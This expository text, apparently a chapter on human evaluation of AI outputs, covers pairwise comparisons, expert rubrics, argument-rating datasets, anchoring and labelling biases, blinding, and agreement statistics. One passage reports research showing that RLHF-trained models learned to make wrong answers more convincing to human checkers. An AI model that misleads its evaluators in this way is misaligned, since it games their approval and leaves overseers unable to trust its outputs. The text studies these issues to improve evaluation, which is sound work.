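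Comparing two outputs also does not give raters knowledge they lack. When Wen and colleagues asked researchers to pick the more successful of two ideas, the researchers did no better than chance. Comparing does not prevent errors that raters share, either. Among systems of similar strength in Ideation Arena, the longer proposal won 56 percent of comparisons on overall quality and 59 percent on specificity. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.75 to 0.88, so several systems must have changed places. The adjustment may overcorrect, since a longer proposal sometimes contains more of the detail that researchers reasonably want.

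### What comparisons leave out

If the managers multiplied all the strengths in the example by ten, every prediction would stay the same. They therefore can't tell from Plan C's strength of 6 whether the plan would keep the wards open. One plan would rank first even if all six were dangerous.

Chen and colleagues let researchers comparing two ideas answer "Both Bad". Their main analysis counted this as a tie, which discards the judgment that neither idea was acceptable. In a second analysis, they added an imaginary idea of acceptable quality and counted every "Both Bad" as two wins for it, one against each real idea. Its score then marked the threshold for acceptable quality on the scale. The order of the systems barely changed, but ideas from the six lowest-ranked systems received "Both Bad" verdicts 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for the top six.

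More simply, the hospital can include its current emergency plan in the comparisons, so that the experts' choices show whether any of the new plans improves on it. If the current plan is also poor, the managers need to ask an absolute question, such as whether the expert would use this plan tonight.

### Picking the odd one out

Sometimes evaluators want to know how alike several outputs are before they ask which is best. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (*IDEAlign*, 2026) studied whether AI comments on students' work contained the same ideas as teachers' comments. They reasoned that people find it hard to put a number on similarity, so they showed experienced teachers three sets of comments on the same piece of work and asked which was most different. For essays, the teachers had to consider only what each set told the student to change, not its tone or length. Seven English teachers completed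 458 of these tasks, and ten mathematics educators completed 640 on comments about classroom discussions.

The proportion of teachers who pick a comment as the odd one out measures how much it differs from the other two. An even split suggests that none of the three stands apart. The method measures similarity, not quality, since the odd one out may be the best of the three. The hospital could use it to check whether its six plans contain six strategies or only two, worded differently.

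### Checklists written by experts

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known attempt to break expert judgment into small questions. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries (Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria such as a fact the reply must contain or jargon it should avoid (HTN's *openai introduces healthbench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health ai systems* (2025)). Each of the 48,562 criteria is worth between −10 and +10 points, and OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to check whether a reply meets it.

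To check these decisions, OpenAI had 186 physicians make some of them too, marking each criterion as met or not met. The exercise used only 34 general criteria, which apply to many conversations, and usually two physicians judged each case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

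That agreement sounds good for medicine partly because physicians marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time. Two people marking at random at that rate would agree in about 65 percent of cases. On a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, the physicians' agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the subject. A yes/no question is shorter but not necessarily easy, because someone still has to decide whether a borderline reply meets the criterion.

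Using a checklist does not remove the need for expertise. *Rubricon* (2026) had non-experts mark 367 criteria from another benchmark, Prof Bench, that experts had already marked. The two groups agreed 64 percent of the time, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.28. *Rubricon* also found that HealthBench's human-written replies do not score highly on HealthBench's own rubrics. The replies may have been poor, or the difference may lie in the task: physicians writing a checklist have time to list everything a reply could usefully contain, while a physician answering a patient picks out what matters most. In that case, the checklist partly measures how much a reply covers.

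Coverage favours long answers, because they have more chances to satisfy a criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated this effect by telling two models to write concise, ordinary or detailed replies, then adjusted the scores of ten models. On standardised cases, the top model stayed first, but the second fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and another overtook it. The adjusted order is only a rough check, because length may affect the other eight models differently.

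*HealthBench Professional*, the benchmark's 2026 successor, uses conversations that clinicians wrote for tasks from their own work. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric in three phases. *HealthBench Professional* also deducts 0.0000294 from a reply's score for every character beyond 2,000 (*MDIA* (2026)), so a 5,000-character reply loses about 0.09. This discourages padding, but it penalizes a necessary warning as much as padding of the same length. In *MDIA*'s tests of an AI system for clinicians, replies under 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out things the rubric required.

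Writing good criteria takes expertise. For *Xpertbench* (2026), models drafted criteria, experts rewrote them and weighted each from 1 to 10, and at least one other expert reviewed the result. Model drafts save time, but an expert who starts from one may not think of what the model left out. The 71 experts who worked on *OfficeTown* examined tasks with 32,274 criteria and recommended 3,842 edits, removals, mergers or splits, about one for every eight criteria. Among other things, they checked whether each criterion was professionally correct, whether a rater could assess it, and whether it would penalise a valid alternative solution.

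### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

A checklist is hard to write for a philosophical argument, because experts do not agree on what a correct answer would contain. Philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, so a panel scoring it from 0 to 1 would mostly record its members' existing opinions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating individual arguments about such questions instead. People on both sides of a debate can often agree that an objection is a good one.

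Experts can judge an objection more easily when they see what it is responding to. For example, the objection that utilitarianism breaks down when there are infinite amounts of happiness is a reasonable reply to someone who defends the theory without qualification, but almost irrelevant to someone who defends it only for finite cases. Each item in the dataset, later named LMCA, therefore pairs a text that takes a position with a critique of that text. The first release had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

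| Dimension | What raters judge |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
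| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It says that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 1 for centrality, since the argument would fail if that premise were a moral claim. They gave it between 0 and 0.1 for strength, since a report of what somebody believes is not a moral claim. Another critique is that the second premise is a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. All three raters gave that critique 1 on both dimensions.

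### Why strength and centrality had to be multiplied

In many other cases the raters could not tell whether a critique was a weak attack on something important or a strong attack on something unimportant. Suppose a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, shows that the system fails some test and claims that the test is extremely important, when in fact it is unimportant. The critique is central but weak if its target is the claim that approval voting passes every important test, and strong but hardly central if its target is the claim that approval voting passes this particular test.

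Multiplying the two scores removes the ambiguity. Centrality is the share of the position that depends on the attacked claims, and strength is the share of those claims that the critique refutes, so their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes. For a real critique of approval voting, one rater gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues kept the separate scores because these helped raters think and explain themselves, but compared raters only on the product.

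The hospital's experts could run into the same problem. Suppose the engineer writes that floods could close the road that fuel trucks use. She might call this a minor fault because floods are rare, while the planner calls it a major fault because the plan depends on the trucks. They may agree on both facts and differ only in which one they scored.

### The rating test

To find out how closely people could agree, Cooper and colleagues randomly selected 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. They first worked without seeing one another's ratings. Then they discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others disagreed.

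Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings with a *loss*, which is 0 when they are identical. The difference in overall scores has a weight of 0.5, and the difference in the product of strength and centrality has a weight of 0.2. Clarity and correctness count for 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue for 0.05 each. When the human rater found a critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall score counted. The table shows the loss between each person's ratings and the group's average final rating, from closest to furthest.

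| Critiques | Before discussion | After discussion | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that all six people rated | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.153 |
| All 52 | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.169 |

Even before discussion, each person's ratings were closer to the final average than those of GPT-5, the best model at the time, although on the smaller set the person furthest from the average was only slightly closer than GPT-5. The comparison favours the people because the average includes their own final ratings. With four raters, excluding each person's own ratings from the average would increase their distance from it after discussion by about a third, but they would still be clearly closer than GPT-5.

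Much of the improvement may have been possible without a meeting. Emery Cooper, the main rater, reviewed most of her ratings before the discussion, and her loss fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult LLM judges' ratings, but felt that rereading had helped far more. Some of her first ratings also followed older versions of the rubric, which may account for part of the change. A panel without time for eight hours of discussion could still have each expert reread their own ratings after a break.

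Most large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a critique needs. Others were careless estimates of how much of a critique was correct, and the raters resolved these easily. By the end, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two people. Three remained:

- In one case, the raters read the text differently and continued to find one another's readings implausible.
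- Another concerned an appeal to intuition about freedom. The critique compared a person born without legs with one whose government had removed them at birth, and claimed that the two are equally unfree. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.
- The last concerned a proposal to move households so that every district matched the country's ethnic proportions. The critique replied that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters disagreed about whether anyone who made such a proposal would already have taken this into account, and their ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

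Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments reduces subjectivity a good deal without eliminating it. The best support comes from one critique whose strength the raters largely agreed on after the discussion, even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. But nobody rated the conclusions under the same conditions, so the test does not measure how much rating arguments reduced subjectivity. There were also only six raters, most of them collaborators on the project, and people from another philosophical tradition might disagree more. The raters' scores moved closer together after the discussion, but that would also have happened if they had talked one another into the same mistake.

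The dataset depends heavily on one rater, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the first 951 critiques. Only some of these had a second rater. Another weakness is that critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, while long ones by the team were almost always strong. Raters did not see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when a model had. A model could therefore predict the ratings fairly well by recognising a critique's style, without following its argument.

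By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings (Cooper and colleagues, in their introduction to the Conceptual Reasoning Index). As in the first release, that is only about 1.5 ratings per argument, and Emery Cooper had rated all but 16 of the arguments. The score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100, so the estimated ceiling of 85 points means a correlation of about 0.85 (Epoch AI). Scores from the two releases are not comparable, because the first release scored models by a loss, where lower is better.

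### Borrowing an existing practice

The managers may not need to invent a rating system. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria they used for the human contestants. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends this approach for other work that is hard to grade. It suggests testing whether an AI system can win a best-paper award at a conference, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest.

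The olympiad's marking scheme was based on decades of practice. Its judges had also marked human solutions to the same problems, so an AI system's score was easy to interpret. Other institutions' judgments would be less informative. Judges of a mathematical proof usually agree on whether it works, while two editors may reasonably disagree about a law review article. Judges of an award may also reward originality or style more than truth. If inspectors already review hospitals' emergency plans, the managers could send them the six AI plans mixed with some written by people, without saying which are which. The managers should first find out whether the inspectors judge how a plan would work or only whether it contains the required sections.

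### A short rubric for the hospital plans

If no suitable inspectors exist, the managers could use a rubric like this one. It begins with two yes/no questions, and evaluation of a plan stops if either answer is yes.

1. Would any patient's life support lose power for longer than its backup lasts? (engineer and physician)
2. Does the plan need equipment or people that the hospital could not get in time? (planner)

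The experts then score the surviving plans from 0 to 4, using 1 and 3 for cases in between.

| Criterion | Rater | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Engineer | Runs out within seven days even if all deliveries arrive | Lasts seven days if all deliveries arrive | Lasts seven days even if two deliveries fail |
| Care | Physician | No order for stopping treatments | An order, but some wards are missing | An order for every ward, and a named person who decides |
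| Staff | Planner | Assumes that everyone comes to work | Allows for absences but names no replacements | Covers every shift with a third of staff absent |
| Links between parts | All three | Several services depend on one road, person or machine | There is an alternative, but nobody has arranged it | The hospital has arranged an alternative |

Finally, each expert answers a question about the whole plan: "If the power failed tonight, would you use this plan as it stands, after changes, or not at all?" Experts who would use more than one plan compare those plans in pairs. The experts explain each answer in a sentence, so the managers can tell a disagreement about floods from a disagreement about wording.

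The fuel criterion specifies how long the fuel must last, but not how the plan should achieve this. A rubric that required two 10,000-litre tanks would penalise a plan that borrowed a generator truck from the army. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, follows a similar principle. Its experts define facts, units and tolerances precisely, but for open-ended tasks they reward any answer that satisfies the constraints.

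The managers should test the rubric before relying on it. *FinProBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on financial work, checks whether each rubric scores good work higher than a deliberately worsened version. The hospital could remove the fuel calculations from one plan and see whether the engineer's score falls. *FinProBench* also has two evaluators score the same work independently, and it revises or removes criteria on which they disagree. The managers should revise unclear wording but be slower to remove a criterion, because the experts may well disagree most about the links between parts. Without a criterion for those links, the experts might all miss the bridge.

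## Keeping judgments independent of anchors, order and labels

A rubric sets out what the experts should judge, but their scores can still depend on things unrelated to the plan. Suppose the engineer gives Plan F a 4, and the physician then gets a form with her score still on it. He was leaning towards a 7 but writes 6. He has learned something if her score made him look again and he found a fault. But if it only pulled his score down, the managers have lost part of an independent judgment, and the two experts appear to agree more than they do.

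Psychologists call this pull *anchoring*. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to pick a number, 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports average answers of 25 percent after the 10 and 45 percent after the 65.

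The *anchoring index* measures the size of the pull:

anchoring index = (average answer after the high number − average answer after the low number) / (high number − low number)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is 20 / 55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the numbers had no influence, and an index of 1 means people's answers moved as far as the numbers did.

### Estate agents and judges

Anchors can sway experts as well as people guessing at an unfamiliar number, such as the membership of the United Nations. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents to value a house and gave them a 10-page booklet with the information that agents normally use. Some booklets listed the house at $65,900, below its appraised value, and others at $83,900, above it. Agents who saw the higher price valued the house more highly. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive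 ability*, found an anchoring index of 67 percent among estate agents.

An agent may reasonably think that whoever set the listing price knew something about the house, though, so part of the movement could be sensible. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack removed this possibility in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). Englich describes two of the experiments in *Blind or Biased?* (2006).

In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether it was too low, too high or about right, and then chose a sentence. Those who had seen nine months chose longer sentences. Some of them may not have believed that the number was random,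 so the researchers had junior lawyers produce it by throwing dice, which were loaded to give the same two demands. These lawyers also chose longer sentences when the number was higher, although 79 percent of them said it was irrelevant to their decision.

An earlier experiment gives a better idea of the size of the anchoring effect. A computer science student played the prosecutor in a rape case and demanded either 12 or 34 months. Trial judges, who had on average more than 15 years' experience, gave sentences almost 8 months longer after the higher demand, an anchoring index of about 0.35. In this line of research, experienced judges were as susceptible as junior lawyers but felt much more certain of their sentences. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) cites other work in which knowledge of the subject weakened anchoring but did not eliminate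 it.

Rachlinski and his colleagues found very large effects themselves. They asked administrative law judges to award damages for mental anguish to a woman whose supervisor had insulted and then fired her. When the woman mentioned a television court programme in which a similar claimant had won $415,300, the median award rose from $6,250 to $50,000. But they concede that some judges may have taken the remark as a sign that the case was serious. They also wonder whether the dice experiment was too odd for participants to take seriously.

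Evidence on anchoring from real cases is mixed. Officials in Maryland made mistakes on sentencing forms, and judges' sentences moved with the mistaken recommendations. This is good evidence because the mistakes gave no information about the crimes. But Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues watched videotapes of real juries deliberating and concluded that people had overstated the danger from the sums lawyers suggest. Unlike a judge or an expert filling in a form alone, a jury argues about a number before using it.

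The results of anchoring replications depend on what people are estimating. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025) asked 180 people to estimate the lengths of rivers after giving them hints of about half or twice the true length. The estimates were on average 1,567 kilometres longer after the high hints. But Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak anchoring when they repeated a famous experiment on what people would pay for ordinary goods, and none with lotteries (summary quoted by Collins in *Replicating anchoring effects*). Scoring a hospital plan out of 10 differs from both tasks, so the managers should expect some anchoring but cannot use these studies to estimate its size.

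### Why a number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman thought the cause was *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start from the anchor and adjust it only until they reach an answer that seems acceptable. If any score from 5 to 7 would seem fair to the physician, he stops at 5 when he starts from 4, and at 7 when he starts from 8. Mussweiler and Strack instead proposed *selective accessibility*. When the physician asks himself whether Plan F could be a 4, he thinks of facts that would fit a 4, such as the missing spare pump, and he still has them in mind when he chooses his own score. People may also assume that they were shown a number for a reason, although that cannot explain the effect of the dice.

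Both main explanations of anchoring are in doubt. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and did not find it. Their river study was a weak test, since the hurried group answered roughly half as many questions in half the time and did not report feeling more hurried, but the other three limited the time for each question, one of them in a laboratory. Röseler and colleagues also regard the other explanation, selective accessibility, as refuted, and FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, an entry in a record of replications, lists a failed replication of one of that theory's key results.

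A newer explanation, by Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, fits rating scales particularly well. They found that people who had just estimated the weight of a raccoon gave a lower weight for a giraffe. Estimating the raccoon's weight changed how people turned their idea of the giraffe's size into pounds, but not the idea itself, because their estimates of its height and of how many grand pianos would balance it stayed the same. Rachlinski and colleagues similarly found that judges imposed shorter sentences when sentencing in months than in years.

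If this is right, an expert who has seen a 4 may give Plan F a lower number without thinking any worse of it. Scales that describe each score in words would then help, because "lasts seven days if all deliveries arrive" means the same whatever number the expert saw last. Choosing the better of two plans might help too, since it requires no number. In one of Röseler and colleagues' studies, people only had to say which of two letters was more common in a grid, and anchoring disappeared. But that task was very different from valuing a plan, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

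### Scores suggested by a machine

An LLM judge can score hundreds of plans in minutes, so evaluators may want it to draft scores for experts to correct. The experts then see a score before forming their own opinion, and they know that an LLM produced it.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested how well teachers correct such drafts. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, so anyone could work out the fair grade. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which made the fair grade 8 and the suggestion too harsh, while the others saw one with a single correct answer, which made the fair grade 2 and the suggestion too lenient. The researchers also randomly told teachers that the 5 came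 from either a colleague or an AI system. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own grades were from the fair grade.

| Fair grade | Suggested grade | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "AI system" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI system. The difference in the table is about 14 percent of the error under the colleague's label, and it rose to 22 percent after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. When the suggestion was too lenient, the difference was not significant, but the data don't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

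The size of the errors under both labels is more striking than the difference between the labels. Teachers who had the answers marked for them still gave grades that were, on average, 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair grade, compared with 3 points if they had accepted the suggestion. Some of the teachers' error must come from their own view of what the work deserved. Every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment cannot show how large the errors would have been without one.

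Goulas and colleagues think that teachers left the harsh grades alone because harshness made the AI system seem competent. That explanation is shaky because the teachers answered the questions about competence after grading, and on average they rated the AI system as less able than the colleague, even when it was harsh. The effect also seemed larger among teachers who were confident with technology, though this finding is too uncertain to rely on. Still, it gives the managers a reason not to assume that the expert who knows most about AI will be the best at correcting it.

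Professionals do not always defer to machines. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so seeing the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The managers therefore can't correct for the label with a fixed adjustment, because they would not know whether to adjust up or down.

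Warnings are easy to give, but their results are mixed. In the research that Mussweiler and colleagues review, telling people about anchoring, and even which way it would shift their answers, did not reduce it. Offering a prize for the most accurate answer did not reduce it either. Warnings about errors by an AI system may work better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of people who had received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the system's results, compared with 81.6 percent of those who had not. But the two groups' estimates of how often the system was wrong did not differ significantly.

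People are also bad at telling whether a suggestion has influenced them. Emery Cooper felt that rereading the LMCA arguments had helped her far more than looking at LLM judges' ratings. She may be right, but most of the junior lawyers also thought the dice were irrelevant. If the models' ratings influenced hers, a comparison with her ratings would make models look slightly better than they are.

An AI-written plan can also include a score for itself. Suppose Plan C begins with the statement that it has a 95 percent chance of keeping every ward open. That figure could be useful if the system's past estimates had been accurate, but the managers have no record showing that they were. They should cut the figure from the experts' copy and, if they want an opinion on it, ask separately at the end.

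### What the rater expects of the source

A label can influence people even without a number. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 Americans, not chosen for expertise, and had each use one of six language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Participants first read a page that introduced their model and gave scores for its abilities. A third read an accurate description, a third read a description of a stronger model, and the rest read a description of a weaker one. Everyone then used their model to create an image, draft a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

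Before starting, people who had read the exaggerated description rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people who had read the understated one rated theirs at 4.79. Using the models narrowed this gap but did not close it, even though, by design, the first group had weaker models on average. If experience had completely replaced the description, the first group's ratings should have ended up lower than the other group's.

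The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of what people produced, which GPT-5 scored against a rubric. But in the acronym task, people who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages and kept closer to the model's wording.

The experiment by Morabito and colleagues does not support their broad conclusion that public rankings based on users' preferences measure expectations at least as much as they measure the models. All the participants had read a name and a description, accurate or not, for the model they were rating, and a ranking that hides the names until people have voted avoids much of the problem. The participants also gave an overall impression of a tool, whereas an expert with a rubric has a text to check. But the result is still a good reason not to tell the hospital's experts that three of the plans came from the newest model and three from an old one.

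### What the rater has just read

An expert scoring the first plan in a batch has no earlier plan to compare it with, so they have to decide what a 7 means while scoring it. Each score can then affect the next in two opposite ways. If the expert has just given Plan D a 3, that score can act as an anchor and pull down the score for Plan A. Or Plan A can look better than usual after such a poor plan and get a higher score, which psychologists call a *contrast effect*. Nobody can predict which effect will be stronger. In one of their studies, Rachlinski and colleagues changed only the order in which judges sentenced two defendants, and the sentences changed.

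The managers can't give every plan an equally favourable place in one list, but they can give each expert a different list. Randomizing the order doesn't remove order effects, but it stops them from favouring the same plan every time, so they become noise that averages out over many raters. With only three experts, independent random orders leave a 44 percent chance that at least two experts will start with the same plan. It would be better to start each expert with a different plan and shuffle the rest.

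If the managers sort the plans from best to worst by an LLM judge's ratings, the experts will soon work out how the judge rated them. It also helps to let the experts read all six plans quickly before scoring any and revisit their first two scores at the end.

### Fluent and persuasive writing

Fluent text takes less effort to follow, and judges can easily mistake that for a better plan. Length can mislead them in the same way, as it may have in Ideation Arena.

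Training can make an AI system's texts more persuasive without making them more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The researchers gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After the training, the answers were correct no more often than before, but people found them more convincing and accepted wrong ones more often.

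The models are now old and the people had little time, so the experiment doesn't show how often experts are misled today. It did show that ordinary training can produce the effect without anyone intending it. The result also fits the prediction by Bowkis and colleagues that training on approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss. An LLM judge is not an obvious remedy, since AI systems that marked undergraduate essays rewarded style over substance, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*.

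The managers can measure how much style affects their own raters. They write two versions of Plan A, one in plain notes and one in polished prose, with the same fuel, staff, equipment and timetable. They then give each version to a random half of a group of emergency planners. Any difference in the average feasibility score, beyond chance, comes from the writing. The managers should leave clarity scores out of this test, because the polished version may really be clearer.

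Specific questions offer some protection during the evaluation itself. An expert who has to write down how many litres of fuel the plan needs, and how many the hospital has, must look past the prose to answer. Asking experts to explain their scores is less certain to help. Rachlinski and colleagues cite research in which having to give reasons weakened anchoring, but giving reasons did not weaken it in their own experiment with judges.

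### Hiding where a text came from

*Blinding* means keeping a text's source from the people who rate it. At the hospital, all six plans come from an AI system, so a general prejudice for or against AI would raise or lower all the scores together without changing the ranking. Blinding would matter if the managers added the current emergency plan, which people wrote, or compared plans from different models.

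Removing names may not be enough to prevent bias, because experts often recognise AI prose, as the LMCA raters did. A rater who has guessed the source can be as biased as one who was told it.

Guesses about which output came from an AI can also be consistently wrong. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, three raters compared 18 pairs of exposure hierarchies, which are lists of feared situations, ordered from easier to harder, that patients work through in therapy. GPT-5 wrote one hierarchy in each pair and an expert wrote the other. The raters correctly identified the AI's hierarchy in only 17 of 54 cases (31.5 percent), while random guessing would be right about half the time.

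One of the three raters could evidently tell the two kinds of list apart but had the labels the wrong way round. This rater was right in only 1 of the 18 pairs, while someone who saw no difference would have been right in about nine. Any prejudice this rater had against AI would therefore have counted against the experts' lists. The managers should ask each expert, after the last score, to guess the source of every plan, and should examine each expert's guesses separately. Either very many or very few correct guesses mean that the expert noticed a difference.

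An expert who gives lower scores to the plans he thinks are AI-written may be prejudiced, or he may have guessed "AI" because the plans were bad. To find out, evaluators can put random labels on the plans in a separate test, as Goulas and colleagues did with grades.

Putting every plan into the same template, with the same headings and a similar length, makes it harder for the panel to recognize where a plan came from. Rewriting all the plans in one style makes it harder still, but can also repair a confused plan or drop a necessary warning. Someone who is not on the panel should therefore compare each rewritten plan with the original.

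### Four steps, in order

The order of the safeguards matters, because nobody can unsee a score.

1. **Blind the plans.** Remove the names of models and authors, any earlier scores, and the plans' estimates of their own chances. Put them all into one template.
2. **Vary the order.** Give each expert a different random order with a different first plan, and keep a record of it.
3. **Collect a private first rating.** Each expert scores all the plans and gives reasons before seeing anyone else's scores, including an LLM judge's.
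4. **Allow revision.** Show the experts the other scores and the reasons for them, and let them change their own. Keep both versions.

In the last step, the experts should name the fact or argument that changed their mind, such as "I had missed that both fuel tanks are in the basement", rather than just say that their first judgment was a bit high. Delphi and other methods for combining experts' judgments organise this kind of feedback in rounds.

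Thinking of reasons why a score could be wrong is a more promising way to counter anchoring than showing experts two opposing scores at the start. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that thinking of such reasons counteracted anchoring in estimates of a used car's value. Experts can do this in the fourth step, before they decide whether to change their scores. It is not safe to rely on opposing scores to cancel out. In court, a second number from the other side seems to reduce the effect of the first only slightly, according to an analysis of legal cases that Palo Alto University quotes.

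Private ratings use up most of the time that a machine's draft scores would have saved. This hardly matters with six plans, but with 600, the managers could have experts rate a random 60 without seeing the draft scores and correct the draft scores for the rest. If the corrected scores are closer to the machine's than the private scores are, the drafts are probably influencing the experts.

### Measuring the pull

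The managers can also measure anchoring directly. Suppose they recruit 40 emergency planners from other hospitals and ask them all to score Plan E. The form shows a "previous score", which the managers have set at random to 4 for half of the planners and 8 for the other half. The first group's average is 5.6 and the second group's is 6.8, so the anchoring index is

(6.8 − 5.6) / (8 − 4) = 1.2 / 4 = 0.30

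The difference between the two groups' ratings is 30 percent of the difference between their meaningless anchors, which gives an anchoring index of 0.30. This estimate is rough. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 percent interval for the index runs from about 0.06 to 0.54, so the managers can be fairly confident that there is some anchoring, but they can't tell whether it is slight or severe.

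A third group that saw no previous score would show how the planners rate without an anchor. If that group averaged 6.4, the low number lowered scores by 0.8 and the high one raised them by 0.4. The managers should tell everyone afterwards that the previous scores were invented, and keep the anchored ratings out of the evaluation. They could instead say from the start that the number is random. This would measure anchoring alone, without the effect of the planners' trust in a colleague's score.

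An index of 0.30 would distort a small panel's scores. The engineer gave Plan F a 4 and the physician, working alone, gave it a 7. If the physician saw the engineer's score first and moved 30 percent of the way towards it, he would give the plan a 6.1. The gap between their scores would shrink from 3 points to 2.1 and the average would fall from 5.5 to 5.05, although neither had learned anything new about the plan.

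## Measuring agreement and deciding how many raters are needed

When each expert scores privately, the managers can work out how much the result depends on who was on the panel. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters gave the same answer. It can be high even when the raters disagree on almost every case that matters.

Suppose the managers have collected 100 plans. For each one, the engineer and the physician both answer the rubric's question about whether any patient's life support would lose power for too long. Each answers yes for five plans, but only one plan is on both lists. They agree about that plan and about the 91 that neither of them flagged, so their agreement is 92 percent. Yet they agree about only one of the nine plans that at least one of them flagged as a danger to patients.

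### Kappa and alpha

Two people who each flagged five plans at random would both say no to about 90.25 percent of the plans and both say yes to 0.25 percent. They would therefore agree 90.5 percent of the time without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two raters' agreement exceeds this level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

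For the two experts, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

Kappa can also mislead. When raters put nearly every case in the same category, kappa can be low even though they agree on most cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided which dogs were fit to breed. They agreed on 53 of the 60, or 88 percent, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly every dog. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that the specialists passed about half the dogs and still agreed on 53, kappa rose to 0.77.

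A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters are bad at spotting faulty items, or that very few items were faulty. Kowalska and colleagues suggest also reporting agreement separately for each possible answer. The engineer and the physician gave ten verdicts of "dangerous" in total, and in two of those cases the other expert gave the same verdict, so their agreement on dangerous plans is 20 percent. On safe plans it is 96 percent. The managers learn more from these two figures than from either the overall agreement of 92 percent or the kappa of 0.16.

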